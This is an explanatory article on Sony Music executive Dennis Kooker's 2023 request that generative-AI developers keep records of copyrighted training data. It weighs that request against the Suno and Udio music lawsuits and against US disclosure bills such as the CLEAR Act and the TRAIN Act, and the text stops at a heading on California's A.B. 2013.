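# Dennis Kooker on transparency and record-keeping of AI training data

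## What did Dennis Kooker ask AI companies to record, and why?

Dennis Kooker is president of the global digital business at Sony Music Entertainment, the recorded-music division of Sony Music Group. In November 2023 he asked the US Congress to make companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) keep records of the copyrighted works they copy into their training data, the material from which a model learns. He argued that without these records, rights holders (record companies, publishers, artists and others who own copyrights) cannot enforce their rights against AI developers.

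According to CDO Club's profile *Dennis Kooker*, Kooker has worked in the music industry since 1995 and held operational jobs at the record company BMG in Britain and Ireland before rising at Sony. Skates reported in *Sony Names New Top Digital Exec* (2012) that he took over Sony's digital business in January 2012, when his predecessor Thomas Hesse left for the media group Bertelsmann.

Kooker's job at Sony Music is largely to sell licences. *Statement of Dennis Kooker* (2023), his written statement to senators, lists close to 300 active catalogue licences, about 600 new agreements a year, about 100 negotiations open at any moment, and roughly 200 conversations with start-ups and established companies about AI products and tools. His company sells what AI developers would prefer to get for free, and records that expose unlicensed copying would strengthen its position. *Sony Music joins AI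 policy group despite legal battles* (2026), in The News International, reports that Sony Music's parent joined an AI policy coalition in September 2026, five days after Sony Music and Universal filed a second suit against the AI music company Suno. These interests don't refute Kooker's argument, but they help explain why he keeps returning to licensing.

### Training and fair use

To train a music model, a developer first copies recordings, often in enormous numbers. Suno told a court that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). Software turns each recording into numbers, usually paired with a description of its genre, mood or instruments. The model predicts a stretch of the sound, and the training program measures how far the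 prediction is from the real recording. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, of which a large model has billions) to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can generate new music from a written prompt. The finished file of parameters contains no list of the recordings, and the developer can delete the copies and keep selling the model.

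Copying a recording without permission ordinarily infringes copyright in the United States. AI developers defend training as fair use, a doctrine that permits some unauthorized copying. Judges decide fair use case by case, after the copying has happened, by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

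Courts have not settled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on material drawn from the headnotes of Westlaw, a rival service. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of points of law. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" and that its use was not fair. The judge also noted that the ROSS engine was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing court opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending AI cases. In October another federal judge heard the AI company Anthropic argue that training on millions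 of song lyrics was fair use, but did not rule that day, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026).

### The five requests of November 2023

Kooker spoke on 29 November 2023 at the seventh AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, convened to inform senators about AI. About a month earlier, technology companies had sent the US Copyright Office their views on AI training. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has issued nearly 10,000 deepfake takedowns* reports that Google, Anthropic and Stability AI were among them, and that Anthropic argued that training on copyrighted material is fair use. Kooker was answering those filings. He complained that the industry also called record-keeping, which he considered "trivially simple", impossible or too burdensome.

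Kooker made five requests to Congress and the federal agencies. He said businesses built with music should get the owner's consent, pay, and give credit. He asked Congress to confirm that copying music to train AI models is not fair use, and he asked for a federal law against cloning an artist's voice or likeness without permission. He also said AI developers should keep accurate records of what they copy, and the public should know whether a human or a machine made the music they hear.

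Kooker's fair-use request is broader than the principle he set out earlier in the same text. The principle concerns models trained to make music that competes in the music market, while the request covers reproducing music to train AI models in general. The fair-use and record-keeping requests depend on each other. If courts decide that a given kind of training is fair use, even a perfect record of it would prove only that the developer did something lawful.

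### Why keep records?

Kooker's main reason was enforcement. A rights holder who sues must show copying, but the copying takes place on the developer's computers, where outsiders can't see it. Kooker told the senators that copyrights cannot be enforced "without evidence as to whether and how creators' works were ...", and that the inability to enforce them "equates to a lack of rights at all".

The ROSS case shows how a court can use such evidence. The start-up's contractor had written about 25,000 training memos, each built around a legal question. Because the memos were available, the trial judge could compare those questions with Westlaw's headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves recounts that the judge examined a batch of 2,830 headnotes and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them.

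Kooker's argument about payment is harder to assess. He said artists will be paid correctly for AI-generated works only with correct attribution, which means working out which training works contributed to a given output. He presented record-keeping as a requirement for attribution. But a list of everything that went into a model does not show which recordings shaped a particular song. Sony AI's *Protecting Creators' Rights in the Age of AI* says that a song from an unlicensed model comes with no record of attribution, though the researchers there believe they can still work out which training data influenced it. Such a method has to score candidate recordings, so someone must first know which recordings to score. Records are therefore necessary for attribution but far from sufficient. A cruder scheme that divided a fee among everyone whose work went in would need only the list.

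Kooker warned that without clear guardrails, training data "cannot be known and will be lost forever", and that the loss "will invariably inhibit fair market licensing". Developers delete files, staff leave, start-ups close, and a law passed later cannot recover a list that nobody made. A record company that does not know what a developer has already used will struggle to set a price, and a developer that expects its use to go unrecorded has less reason to buy a license. Kooker gave no example of a developer that had lost its records, and "invariably" is too strong, because Sony Music has since licensed its recordings to an AI music company without any federal record-keeping law in place.

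Kooker's broadest reason was that consumers cannot have "safe and trustworthy AI" if developers have no meaningful responsibility to keep records of the inputs they copied. This is the least developed part of his case. He did not describe any harm to listeners from missing records, and he turned at once to the American jobs that depend on copyright. His argument implies that a developer should be able to answer for what it put into a product, which is reasonable but would apply equally to training data that nobody owns.

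### Records, disclosure and labels

The word "transparency" does two jobs in Kooker's statement, and it is easy to read him as asking for something he did not quite ask for. Three separate practices are involved:

- Record-keeping is a developer's retention of information on what it copied for training, whether or not anyone outside ever sees it.
- Disclosure means giving information about training data to the public, a regulator or a rights holder.
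- Output labelling tells listeners whether a person or an AI system made a piece of music.

Record-keeping, public disclosure and labelling can each exist without the others. A developer might keep a complete list of its training data but not publish it, or publish a vague summary without keeping a list. A streaming service might label every AI-generated track without telling users what the model learned from. The music industry launched a labelling initiative of this kind for streaming platforms in July 2026, as Curl reported in *Music Industry Launches AI Labeling Initiative for Streaming Platforms* (2026).

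Kooker calls for openness about training inputs in his passage on trust, where he objects to developers having "no transparency around how those inputs are used and maintained" and urges guardrails on transparency and record-keeping. He does not explicitly ask for disclosure of training data in any of his five numbered requests. The one headed "Assure Transparency for Consumers and Artists" is about labelling. He comes closest in the request for consent, where he calls it essential to understand why a developer is training a model, what products will result and how those products will make money.

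Kooker's argument still requires disclosure, because a record can't serve as evidence if no rights holder, regulator or court can consult it. Schumer seems to have understood the request to include disclosure. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said that protections for creators might include transparency about the data AI systems use.

### What the request leaves open

Kooker set out principles without drafting statutory language, which is reasonable in a short statement to a forum. The one bill he praised, a draft called the No FAKES Act, concerns voices and likenesses. His statement predates the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act and does not mention the EU AI Act. Anyone turning his record-keeping request into law, or judging whether an existing law meets it, would have to settle four questions.

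1. What must a developer record? Kooker refers in different places to "training data", to inputs that developers copied into their models, and to the copyrighted works they use. These are different duties. A duty limited to copyrighted works obliges the developer to find out which works are under copyright, whereas a duty to log everything copied does not. Somebody also has to cover copying by contractors, who did the work in the ROSS case.

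2. In what detail? He wanted records that are "strong and accurate". His reference to what copyrighted works companies use suggests a work-level record, one that identifies each individual work, as opposed to a summary of sources, but he did not say so. Even a full list of titles might fall short. Sony accuses Udio, another AI music company, of evading YouTube's barriers against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026), and only a record of where each file came from would bear on that.

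3. Who may see it? The public, a regulator, a rights holder with a plausible complaint and a judge are all possible readers. A developer that would resist publishing its training data to competitors might accept showing part of it to a court.

4. What follows a failure? Here the statement wavers. In one place Kooker wants companies to "be required to keep records"; in the numbered list the heading is "Incentivize Accurate Recordkeeping", and the aim is to ensure that incentives are in place. He proposed no penalty, no supervising agency and no period for which developers must retain the records. Yet a complete list could be the best evidence against the company that keeps it, so a developer facing a weak penalty might sensibly prefer to have no list.

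### Later remarks

Since 2023 Kooker has talked much more about licences than about records. He came closest to discussing records again in March 2025, when Sony Music co-led a $16 million investment in Vermillio, a start-up whose software looks for uses of protected material online and manages payments for licensed content. He praised the company's commitment to "proper consent, clear attribution and appropriate compensation" in a comment published in Hypebot's *Sony Music backs AI rights startup Vermillio in $16M funding round*. Vermillio had worked with Sony on an AI remix project with The Orb and David Gilmour, which appears to be the experiment Kooker had described to the senators without naming the artists. In Axios' *Sony Music backs AI rights startup Vermillio* (2025), he said the project showed that "training the right way" was possible. He may be right, but the project drew on the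 music and artwork of a single album, with the artists' approval, and keeping track of training data is not difficult at that size.

Later that month he spoke in London at the launch of the annual report of IFPI, the record industry's global trade body. He criticized AI companies' campaign for wider fair use and for text-and-data-mining exceptions, which let developers copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. He argued that data is an "essential cost of doing business". He said licensed music services probably pay rights holders more than $50 billion a year, and asked how they could compete with AI services that paid nothing for content. At the following year's launch he presented AI as a chance to expand the market and bring fans closer to artists, provided that artists get paid. Neither Music Week's *As IFPI reveals global market results, industry leaders address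 threats and opportunities* (2025) nor its *IFPI Global Music Report* (2026) reports him raising training records.

Between those two events, in November 2025, Sony Music licensed recordings to Klay Vision, which became the first AI developer to sign with all three major record groups, according to *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*. Thomas Hesse, Kooker's predecessor at Sony, is one of Klay's founders. Kooker said Sony wanted to work with companies that understand that "proper licenses are needed from rightsholders", as Music Business Worldwide reported in *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*. Klay describes its model as "trained entirely on licensed music".

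A record company can use a licence to get much of what Kooker wanted from Congress, by making its permission conditional on records and reports. But a licence binds only the developers who sign it, and an outsider who wants to check a claim like Klay's needs those same records.

Kooker appears to have made no public comment on any specific disclosure law, but his company's parent, Sony Music Group, has endorsed the TRAIN Act, a Senate bill to give copyright holders access to training records. The endorsement is listed in *Welch Leads Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2024), from the Office of Senator Peter Welch.

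## Do rights holders need training records, and can developers keep them?

Kooker's request depends on the claims that rights holders cannot enforce copyright without evidence of use and that developers would find record-keeping "trivially simple". The lawsuits over AI music are a good test of the first claim. The major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 without a training record from either, and have since searched the training data of both.

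### Harleston's Catch-22

In 2023 Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, made a sharper version of the enforcement argument in written answers to senators, published as *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston*. He described a "Catch-22": because developers keep their training data private, owners have to sue to find out whether their work was used, but they cannot sue without proof that it was. Harleston wanted Congress to let rights holders see detailed training records without going to court. He also wanted developers to make everything they train on available, with no exception for trade secrets, which is much more than Kooker asked for.

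The circular problem Harleston describes is less severe in court. To start a case in US federal court, a plaintiff needs only factual allegations that make copying plausible. Proof can come later, in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The practical question is therefore how much an owner can plausibly allege about training data that nobody outside the company has seen.

### Suing without a list

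The record companies asked for lists of training material before they sued. In April 2024 they asked Udio for everything it had used to develop its models, and Udio refused, according to Sony Music's *Complaint* (2026) in a later suit. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, made a similar demand of Suno. Suno defends its refusal in its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), arguing that the association wanted a list that included other people's works and did not promise to keep it from Suno's competitors. That is a fair objection to the letter's breadth, but it wouldn't justify refusing to tell Sony about Sony's own recordings.

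Without a list, the record companies argued from what they could observe. In UMG Recordings' *Amended Complaint* (2025), a revision of the original suit against Udio, they argued that Udio could not imitate so many styles so well unless it had copied popular recordings in bulk. Udio had not denied this when accused, but had called its training data "competitively sensitive" and its copying fair use. The companies also prompted Udio with descriptions of particular recordings, giving the subject, genre, artist, instruments and vocal style, and it repeatedly returned music that closely matched them.

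The circular problem Harleston described did not stop the largest record companies from suing Udio and Suno, or from getting both to admit the basic fact of copying. Udio conceded that its training data "presumably included" recordings that the plaintiffs owned, and Suno made much the same admission about the tens of millions of recordings it had used.

Prompt testing could not give rights holders a full list of works. It proceeds one song at a time, and Sony Music describes it as "painstaking trial and error". It also works better for famous songs, and a developer can defeat it by filtering out close imitations without changing the training data. The complaint against Suno named 560 recordings. The record companies later explained that these were only illustrative, because Suno would not disclose what it had trained on, as reported in PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second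 suit against Suno* (2026).

### Searching the training data

They got the rest through discovery. Their experts inspected Udio's training data in secured rooms at its lawyers' office and identified recordings with a service called Audible Magic. The service holds a database of audio fingerprints, which are numerical signatures computed from recordings that copyright holders have submitted. The experts computed a fingerprint for each file in the training data, and Audible Magic compared these with its database. A match shows that the file reproduces a known recording, whatever its file name. Sony Music says the search found hundreds of thousands of files that matched recordings it or its affiliates control.

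The plaintiffs used the same method to find "millions" of their recordings in Suno's files, according to their court filing, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*. Fingerprinting the files took two trips to Suno's lawyers' office and two full weeks of work. The whole search ran from 3 November 2025 to 2 January 2026.

The search took about two months, but getting permission for it took far longer. Suno circulated draft inspection rules in January 2025, and the two sides did not agree on how to use Audible Magic until October. Suno says the record companies made vague proposals and went silent for weeks, while the companies point out that Suno consented to the fingerprinting in June and withdrew its consent in July. The plaintiffs received the results in mid-January 2026, almost nineteen months after they sued.

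Warner Music Group settled with Suno and signed a licensing deal in November 2025, while the search was still running. Kooker had warned that missing records would hold back licensing, but a large company with a live lawsuit can evidently reach such a deal before it knows which of its recordings a developer used. It is unclear whether Warner got the right price.

### What the courts did with the evidence

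In May 2026 Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 recordings to the Suno case, and Sony asked to add 30,442 to the Udio case. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so a longer list raises the possible damages. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* puts the theoretical maximum against Suno at around $84 million for the original 560 works and more than $9 billion for the longer list.

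Both judges refused. Alvin Hellerstein, the federal judge in New York, ruled on 29 June that adding so many works would require substantial extra document production and change the scope of the case, which stayed at 333 works (Music Business Worldwide, *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, 2026). F. Dennis Saylor, the judge in Massachusetts, refused the Suno request in August for similar reasons. Both said the record companies could pursue the other recordings separately. Sony did so in July with a new suit against Udio over 30,117 recordings, and Universal and Sony did so in September with one against Suno over 60,202.

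The parties also fought over Udio's request in June that the New York court seal the total number of audio files Udio had allegedly trained on. Its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, argued that the size of a training set reveals strategic choices about a model's design. Sony replied that the total alone reveals nothing about how Udio built its models, and that the public is entitled to know the scale of the copying. Udio did not try to seal the 30,442 recordings that Sony had identified, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music urges court to reject Udio's bid*. This suggests that showing an owner which of its works a developer used may do the developer less commercial harm than publishing figures about the whole collection.

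No court has yet ruled on fair use in any of these cases. Sony is the only major record company still suing Udio, since Universal and Warner settled in late 2025. Judge Jeannette Vargas, who now has the original Udio case, has ordered the company to produce a sample of its prompt and output logs by 18 December 2026 and has adjourned all conferences without a new date, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). In the newer Suno case, the company has asked Saylor to pause everything until he decides fair use in the original one. Motions that could decide fair use in the original case are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

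Kooker's enforcement claim is partly right. Without a list, the record companies could file only short complaints at first, and they had to spend about a year and a half, use a team of experts and bring another round of lawsuits. But they were still able to sue and get the evidence.

They got it partly by luck, because Udio still had the files for the experts to fingerprint. If Udio had deleted them and kept no log, there would have been nothing to fingerprint. Sony now alleges that keeping those files as a permanent library is itself an unlawful use, which gives other developers a reason to delete their audio once training is over. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, but many developers will delete files long before anyone threatens to sue. Kooker's fear that the facts could be lost forever did not come true here, but US copyright law did nothing to prevent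 it.

### The small rights holder

An independent musician has the same legal right to discovery as Sony but is much less likely to get that far. Zachary Bishop, an electronic artist from Iowa who performs as Zanther, sued Udio on 4 December 2026 over four songs. His best evidence is a track Udio produced in August 2025, when he entered the prompt "Song in the style of Zanther". *Zanther sues Udio over AI song copies and stream ripping* (Boles, 2026) reports that he alleges about 30 seconds of the track substantially reproduce the chorus of one of his songs. Bishop has a case because the model happened to produce that track. A musician whose songs were in the same training data but left no audible trace in the model's output would have very little to put in a complaint.

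Small owners also can't rely on the searches that the majors paid for. In September 2025 Suno objected to the record companies' plan to match its files against recordings belonging to competitors outside the case. The following month the record companies offered to leave those competitors out of the analysis, and Suno agreed. That was reasonable between Suno and the majors, since Sony shouldn't learn what Suno took from a rival. But as a result, the most thorough outside examination of Suno's training data so far produced no answers for independent artists.

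Rights holders can share the cost through class actions or collecting societies. The country artist Tony Justice is pursuing a proposed class action against Suno, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many. Saylor let its claims over stream-ripping and Suno's outputs go ahead in August, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno*. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, won most of its case against Suno in July. The Munich court ordered Suno to stop using the works without consent, pay damages and provide information, though the judgment is not final, according to CMS's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker*. Both routes help, but they take years and still have to start with a few works that somebody can already connect to the model.

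Harleston's argument is therefore strongest for people he does not represent. Universal could afford to sue first and find out later whether its music had been used in training. For an owner of forty songs, finding out through a lawsuit may cost more than the songs could earn in damages, so a right to ask the developer directly would be worth far more to that owner than to Universal.

### Proof of copying does not settle the case

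In a copyright suit, a training record shows whether the developer copied a work, but not whether the plaintiff owns it. The plaintiff must prove both, and Suno insists on proof of ownership for every recording. Suno argues that for 60,000 recordings, the record companies would have to produce contracts and assignments, some of them decades old, from thousands of artists.

A training record also doesn't decide whether a use is fair. Saylor's August ruling shows that a longer list can matter little until a court decides that question. He accepted that the record companies were entitled to pursue valid claims, but wrote that a ruling on fair use "will likely resolve the predominant issue in this case", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

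The claims about YouTube depend on where the files came from. Suno told the record companies in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with open-source tools, and Udio has also admitted taking audio from YouTube. The plaintiffs say both companies circumvented the "rolling cipher", an encryption measure that hides the address of the media file. US law separately prohibits circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Saylor and Hellerstein have let these claims proceed but have not decided how the tools work or whether the cipher controls access in the legal sense.

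The source of the files can also affect whether training counts as fair use. Complete Music Update (2026) cites the case authors brought against Anthropic, in which the judge accepted training on books as fair use only if the developer started from legitimately sourced copies. Anthropic had used millions of pirated ebooks and settled for $1.5 billion.

### How hard is it to keep a record?

If a record means a log of files, Kooker is right that keeping one is "trivially simple." If a developer downloads 100 million audio files and writes a 200-byte entry for each, with the web address, the date, a short code computed from the file's contents, and the models that trained on it, the log takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If each file is three minutes long at 128 kilobits per second, it takes up about 2.9 megabytes, and the audio totals roughly 290 terabytes, more than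 14,000 times the size of the log. A company that can store and process the audio can store the log. The downloading software already has the web address, because it needs it to fetch the file. A developer that bought a ready-made dataset, though, knows only what the seller wrote down.

Turning the log into a list of works and owners is much harder. A recording and the composition it captures have separate copyrights, usually with different owners, and a composition may have several writers with different publishers. One hit song can appear as an official upload, a lyric video, a live version and a fan's copy with the wrong title. Harleston told senators that music already has standard codes, such as the ISRC for a recording and the ISWC for a composition, and that the industry could send this data to AI developers through its existing systems. That is true of music a record company delivers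 under a licence, but a file ripped from YouTube may arrive without a code.

The plaintiffs' own experience is the best evidence of how hard it is to link copyright registrations to recordings. After Audible Magic returned its matches from Suno's data, Sony's staff identified works that they believed Sony had registered with the Copyright Office, compiled the certificates, looked up the ISRCs by hand and compared them with the matches. Universal searched its rights manually and consulted artists' representatives. Four months passed between the results and the request to add recordings, and the two companies still put forward only what they called a representative subset. If Sony cannot quickly link its own registrations to its recordings, a start-up cannot be expected to do so for every rights holder.

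### California's A.B. 412

This difficulty is central to the dispute over A.B. 412, a California bill introduced in 2025. It would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works they train on and to answer owners who ask about their works. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that small developers could not comply because there is no simple way to check a large collection of online material against copyright registrations. It argued that the cost would drive out start-ups and leave the market to large technology companies, which can afford lawyers and licences.

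The objection is a good one against any law that makes the developer work out who owns each work, but it is much weaker against a duty to keep a log and respond to requests. The owner can supply the recording, its codes and some evidence of ownership, so the developer only has to check one file against its own collection. The Suno search suggests that this is feasible for music, since Suno admits using tens of millions of recordings and two weeks of fingerprinting covered its training data. A developer that fingerprinted recordings as it downloaded them could answer later requests with little work, even after deleting the audio.

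Fingerprinting identifies a particular recording, so a songwriter whose work appears only in other people's cover versions could easily get a false "no". A start-up would also have to deal with bogus and repetitive requests. These are reasons to allow fees, time limits and an exemption for very small developers, but they don't justify keeping no log. The bill stalled in the state Senate in July 2025, which put off any further vote until 2026.

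### Could attribution replace records?

Perhaps nobody would need a log if software could work out from a finished song which recordings had shaped it. Sony AI, the research arm of Kooker's parent group, tested such a method in 2025. The direct way to measure a recording's influence would be to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for every recording would be far too expensive. The researchers instead took a piece of music that a text-to-music model had generated and adjusted the model so that it partly "unlearned" that piece. They then checked which training recordings the model had become worse at predicting, and presumed that those with the largest drop in prediction accuracy had contributed most.

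The team tested the method under many settings to see whether its rankings were consistent, and compared them with rankings based only on how similar the recordings sounded. They concluded that unlearning can be adapted to music models trained on large datasets, but a royalty system would require more than that. Nobody can check the rankings for a large model against correct answers, because getting those answers would require all the retraining that the method is designed to avoid.

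It could not replace records, because only someone who has both the model and the training recordings can use it. It also measures influence, whereas the record companies allege copying. If a developer copied a recording without permission or a valid defence, the owner would have a claim even if the recording had almost no effect on any song the model generates. A log would show that copy even though an influence score might not.

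## Would US disclosure bills provide such records?

No federal law requires a developer to keep such a log or to show it to copyright owners. Since 2024 members of Congress have proposed two ways to change this. Bills by Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would make developers file notices about their training data with the US Copyright Office. Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would instead let a copyright owner subpoena a developer for information about its training data. California has already enacted a law, but it requires only general descriptions of datasets.

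Kooker's statement left open what a developer must record, in what detail, who may see the record, and what happens if the developer fails to comply. The bills differ on these points. A good way to compare them is to consider a musician who owns one song and suspects that a developer trained on it.

### The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act

Schiff introduced this bill as H.R. 7913 in April 2024, while still in the House. U.S. Congress' *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* (2024) would require anyone who creates or significantly alters a training dataset for a generative AI system to send a notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The notice would contain a "sufficiently detailed summary" of any copyrighted works in the dataset. It would be due 30 days before the system reached consumers, or within 30 days of the law taking effect if the system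 was already available. The Register would put every notice in a public database.

The bill requires only a summary, though some press accounts described a duty to submit a full list of works. It doesn't define "sufficiently detailed", which the Register would do by regulation. The musician could search the database for the song if the Register required a title and an artist for every recording, but would learn almost nothing if the Register accepted a summary such as "about 40 million commercial recordings, mostly from video-sharing sites". The EU AI Act also uses "sufficiently detailed" for its own training-data summary.

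The timetable was also badly drafted. The Register would have 180 days after the law took effect to issue the regulations, but notices for existing systems would be due after 30 days. Developers might have had to file five months before learning how much detail to give.

If the dataset was publicly available online, the notice would also have to give its web address, so an owner could search the files. That would help with open collections of text or images, but it would do little for musicians, since neither Suno nor Udio has published its training data.

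The bill requires notice from whoever makes or alters the dataset, which would include a contractor like the one ROSS used. But a company that trained on another firm's dataset without changing it would not have to give notice. The bill also applies only to systems designed for consumers, so it might not cover a music generator built for film studios.

The bill does not require developers to retain records. A developer would need some sort of inventory to write the notice, and the public database would preserve that notice even if the developer deleted everything else. This partly addresses Kooker's fear that the facts will be lost. But the notice is a summary whose accuracy depends on whoever wrote it, and nobody can check it once the files and logs are gone.

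The civil penalty for failing to comply is at least $5,000. The bill sets no maximum, does not specify who would impose it, and gives copyright owners no right to sue over a missing notice. If penalties stayed near the minimum, a developer would do better to pay the penalty than to file an honest notice, because the notice could support infringement claims worth far more.

The record companies' trade body backed the bill, as did groups representing actors, writers and songwriters. The main objection was that copyright covers almost everything online. US law protects a work automatically once somebody writes it down or records it, and the bill covered every protected work, so a developer would have had to account for holiday photographs and forum posts as well as hit songs. No developer could identify the owners of billions of web pages. That is a strong argument for requiring only a loose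 summary, though one would be useless to the owner of a single song. The House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The CLEAR Act

After moving to the Senate, Schiff tried again in February 2026, when he and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act (CLEAR Act). More than 25 creators' groups support it, according to *WHAT THEY'RE SAYING* (2026) from Schiff's office. The record industry's trade body is again among them, as are ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for songwriters, according to *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026) from the law firm Snell & Wilmer.

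The new bill, U.S. Congress' *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), is better drafted. It requires the notice to contain a sufficiently detailed summary of "each copyrighted work in the training dataset", which implies an entry for every work. The duty applies to anyone who uses a dataset to train or release a generative model, so a company that buys its data ready-made must still account for it. The bill covers models that a company gives away or uses commercially inside its own organization. For models already in use, the notice is due within 30 days after the Register issues the regulations.

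Schiff and Curtis excluded unregistered holiday photographs by narrowing their bill's definition of a copyrighted work. It covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and sound recordings from before February 1972, which have their own federal rules and whose owners list them with the Office in schedules. The bill therefore doesn't cover unregistered songs. This matters less for American musicians because the owner of a US work must already register it before suing for infringement. But many independent musicians register only when a dispute arises, and by then the developer may have filed its notice.

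The owner of one registered song could probably find it in the database if the developer had recognized it, but recognizing songs would be difficult. Sony's staff needed months to link the company's own registrations to files that Audible Magic had already identified, and the CLEAR Act would require every developer to do this for every registered work in its data. The bill gives owners no way to help by supplying recordings or codes. Developers would miss many songs, so an owner who found nothing in the database could not tell whether the developer had never used the song or had used it without listing it in the notice.

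Unlike the 2024 bill, the CLEAR Act lets an owner sue a developer that uses a work without submitting the required notice. The court can impose a civil penalty, order the developer to stop using the work until it files the notice, and award the owner's legal fees.

The penalty is at least $5,000 "for each instance" of failing to submit the notice, up to a total of $2.5 million a year. The text doesn't settle whether an instance is a missing notice or a work that the notice should have covered. On the first reading, a developer that released one model without filing might owe just $5,000, however many songs it had used. On the second, the minimum penalties reach the annual cap at 500 works:

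500 × $5,000 = $2.5 million

Sony's attempt to add 30,442 recordings to its first Udio case shows how much the cap matters. At $5,000 each, without a cap, the penalties would be

30,442 × $5,000 = $152.2 million

With the cap, Udio would pay $2.5 million for the year, or about $82 per recording, and the money would go to the Copyright Office instead of Sony. Admitting in a notice to using the same recordings could help Sony claim up to $4.6 billion in statutory damages, or $150,000 per recording, if a court found wilful infringement. A developer that compared only these sums would not file a notice.

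The injunction is a more serious threat because the annual cap does not limit it. If judges read the bill as allowing them to halt a model's release until its developer files, most companies would file. But only the owner of a work the developer used can sue. A musician who doesn't know whether their song was in the training data has to allege that it was, as in an infringement suit. The right to sue would be most useful against companies like Suno, which has already admitted to training on nearly everything.

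Like its predecessor, the CLEAR Act contains no duty to retain records after the notice goes in.

### The TRAIN Act

The TRAIN Act would require no public filing. Welch reintroduced it in July 2025 with Schiff and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. A House version, H.R. 7209, followed in January 2026, as reported in Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain*. The sponsors argue that owners, "particularly small creators", have no reliable way to confirm whether AI companies used their work, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025).

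The procedure in U.S. Congress' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) would work as follows:

1. The owner, or someone authorized to act for the owner, forms a "subjective good faith belief" that a developer trained a generative model on at least one of the owner's works.
2. The owner sends a proposed subpoena to the clerk of any federal district court, with a sworn declaration. The declaration sets out the belief, gives the purpose as finding out whether the developer used the owner's works, and promises to use the answer only to protect the owner's rights.
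3. If the papers are in order, the clerk must sign the subpoena. No judge weighs the evidence, and the owner doesn't need to have filed a lawsuit.
4. The developer must "expeditiously" hand over copies of the works it used, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" what they were. It has to disclose only works that the requester probably owns or controls.
5. The owner may not pass the material to anyone else without authorization or consent.
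6. If the developer fails to comply, a court will presume that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise. If the owner made the request in bad faith, the court can impose sanctions on the owner.

US copyright law already has something similar. Since 1998, a copyright owner has been able to get a subpoena from a court clerk requiring an internet company to identify an alleged infringer.

This bill is the best of the federal bills for the owner of one song. An owner could easily form an honest belief that a company like Suno had trained on their work. Under the bill, Zachary Bishop could have asked Udio about his whole catalogue before suing over four songs. An artist whose music left no audible trace in the model's output could ask too. The answer would be a record of individual works, and the bill doesn't exclude unregistered songs.

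The bill also protects developers' secrets fairly well. Suno objected to a demand for a list that included other people's works, with no promise of confidentiality, and an owner could not use the bill to make that kind of demand. But this protection might also prevent musicians from pooling the answers they receive, which they would want to do before bringing a class action. The bill does not specify whose consent they would need to pool them.

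The bill's largest gap is that developers can hand over only what they have. Unlike A.B. 412, the stalled California bill, it does not require developers to document training data, and its subpoenas follow the ordinary federal rules, which cover documents the recipient possesses or controls. A developer that had deleted its audio and kept no log could truthfully reply that it had nothing to produce. It would then have a good argument that it had complied, and the presumption of copying would not apply, which would give developers a new reason to delete their records.

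A small amendment could reverse this by giving developers an incentive to keep accurate records. If Congress treated missing records as a failure to comply, a developer without a log would be presumed to have copied from every owner who asked, so a log would be a developer's best defence. The heading of Kooker's request called for accurate records, but he did not propose this mechanism. His company's parent endorsed the bill without such a clause.

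The bill's practical details also need work. It sets no fee, fixed deadline or limit on the number of requests, and it doesn't exempt small companies. The owner doesn't have to supply a recording to match against the developer's files, so a songwriter could send a list of titles and the developer would have to find them among millions of badly labelled files. A developer could object under the subpoena rules that a request is unduly burdensome, but then a judge would have to get involved after all, which Universal could afford more easily than Bishop.

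Even where the presumption applies, the developer can still rely on fair use.

### California's A.B. 2013

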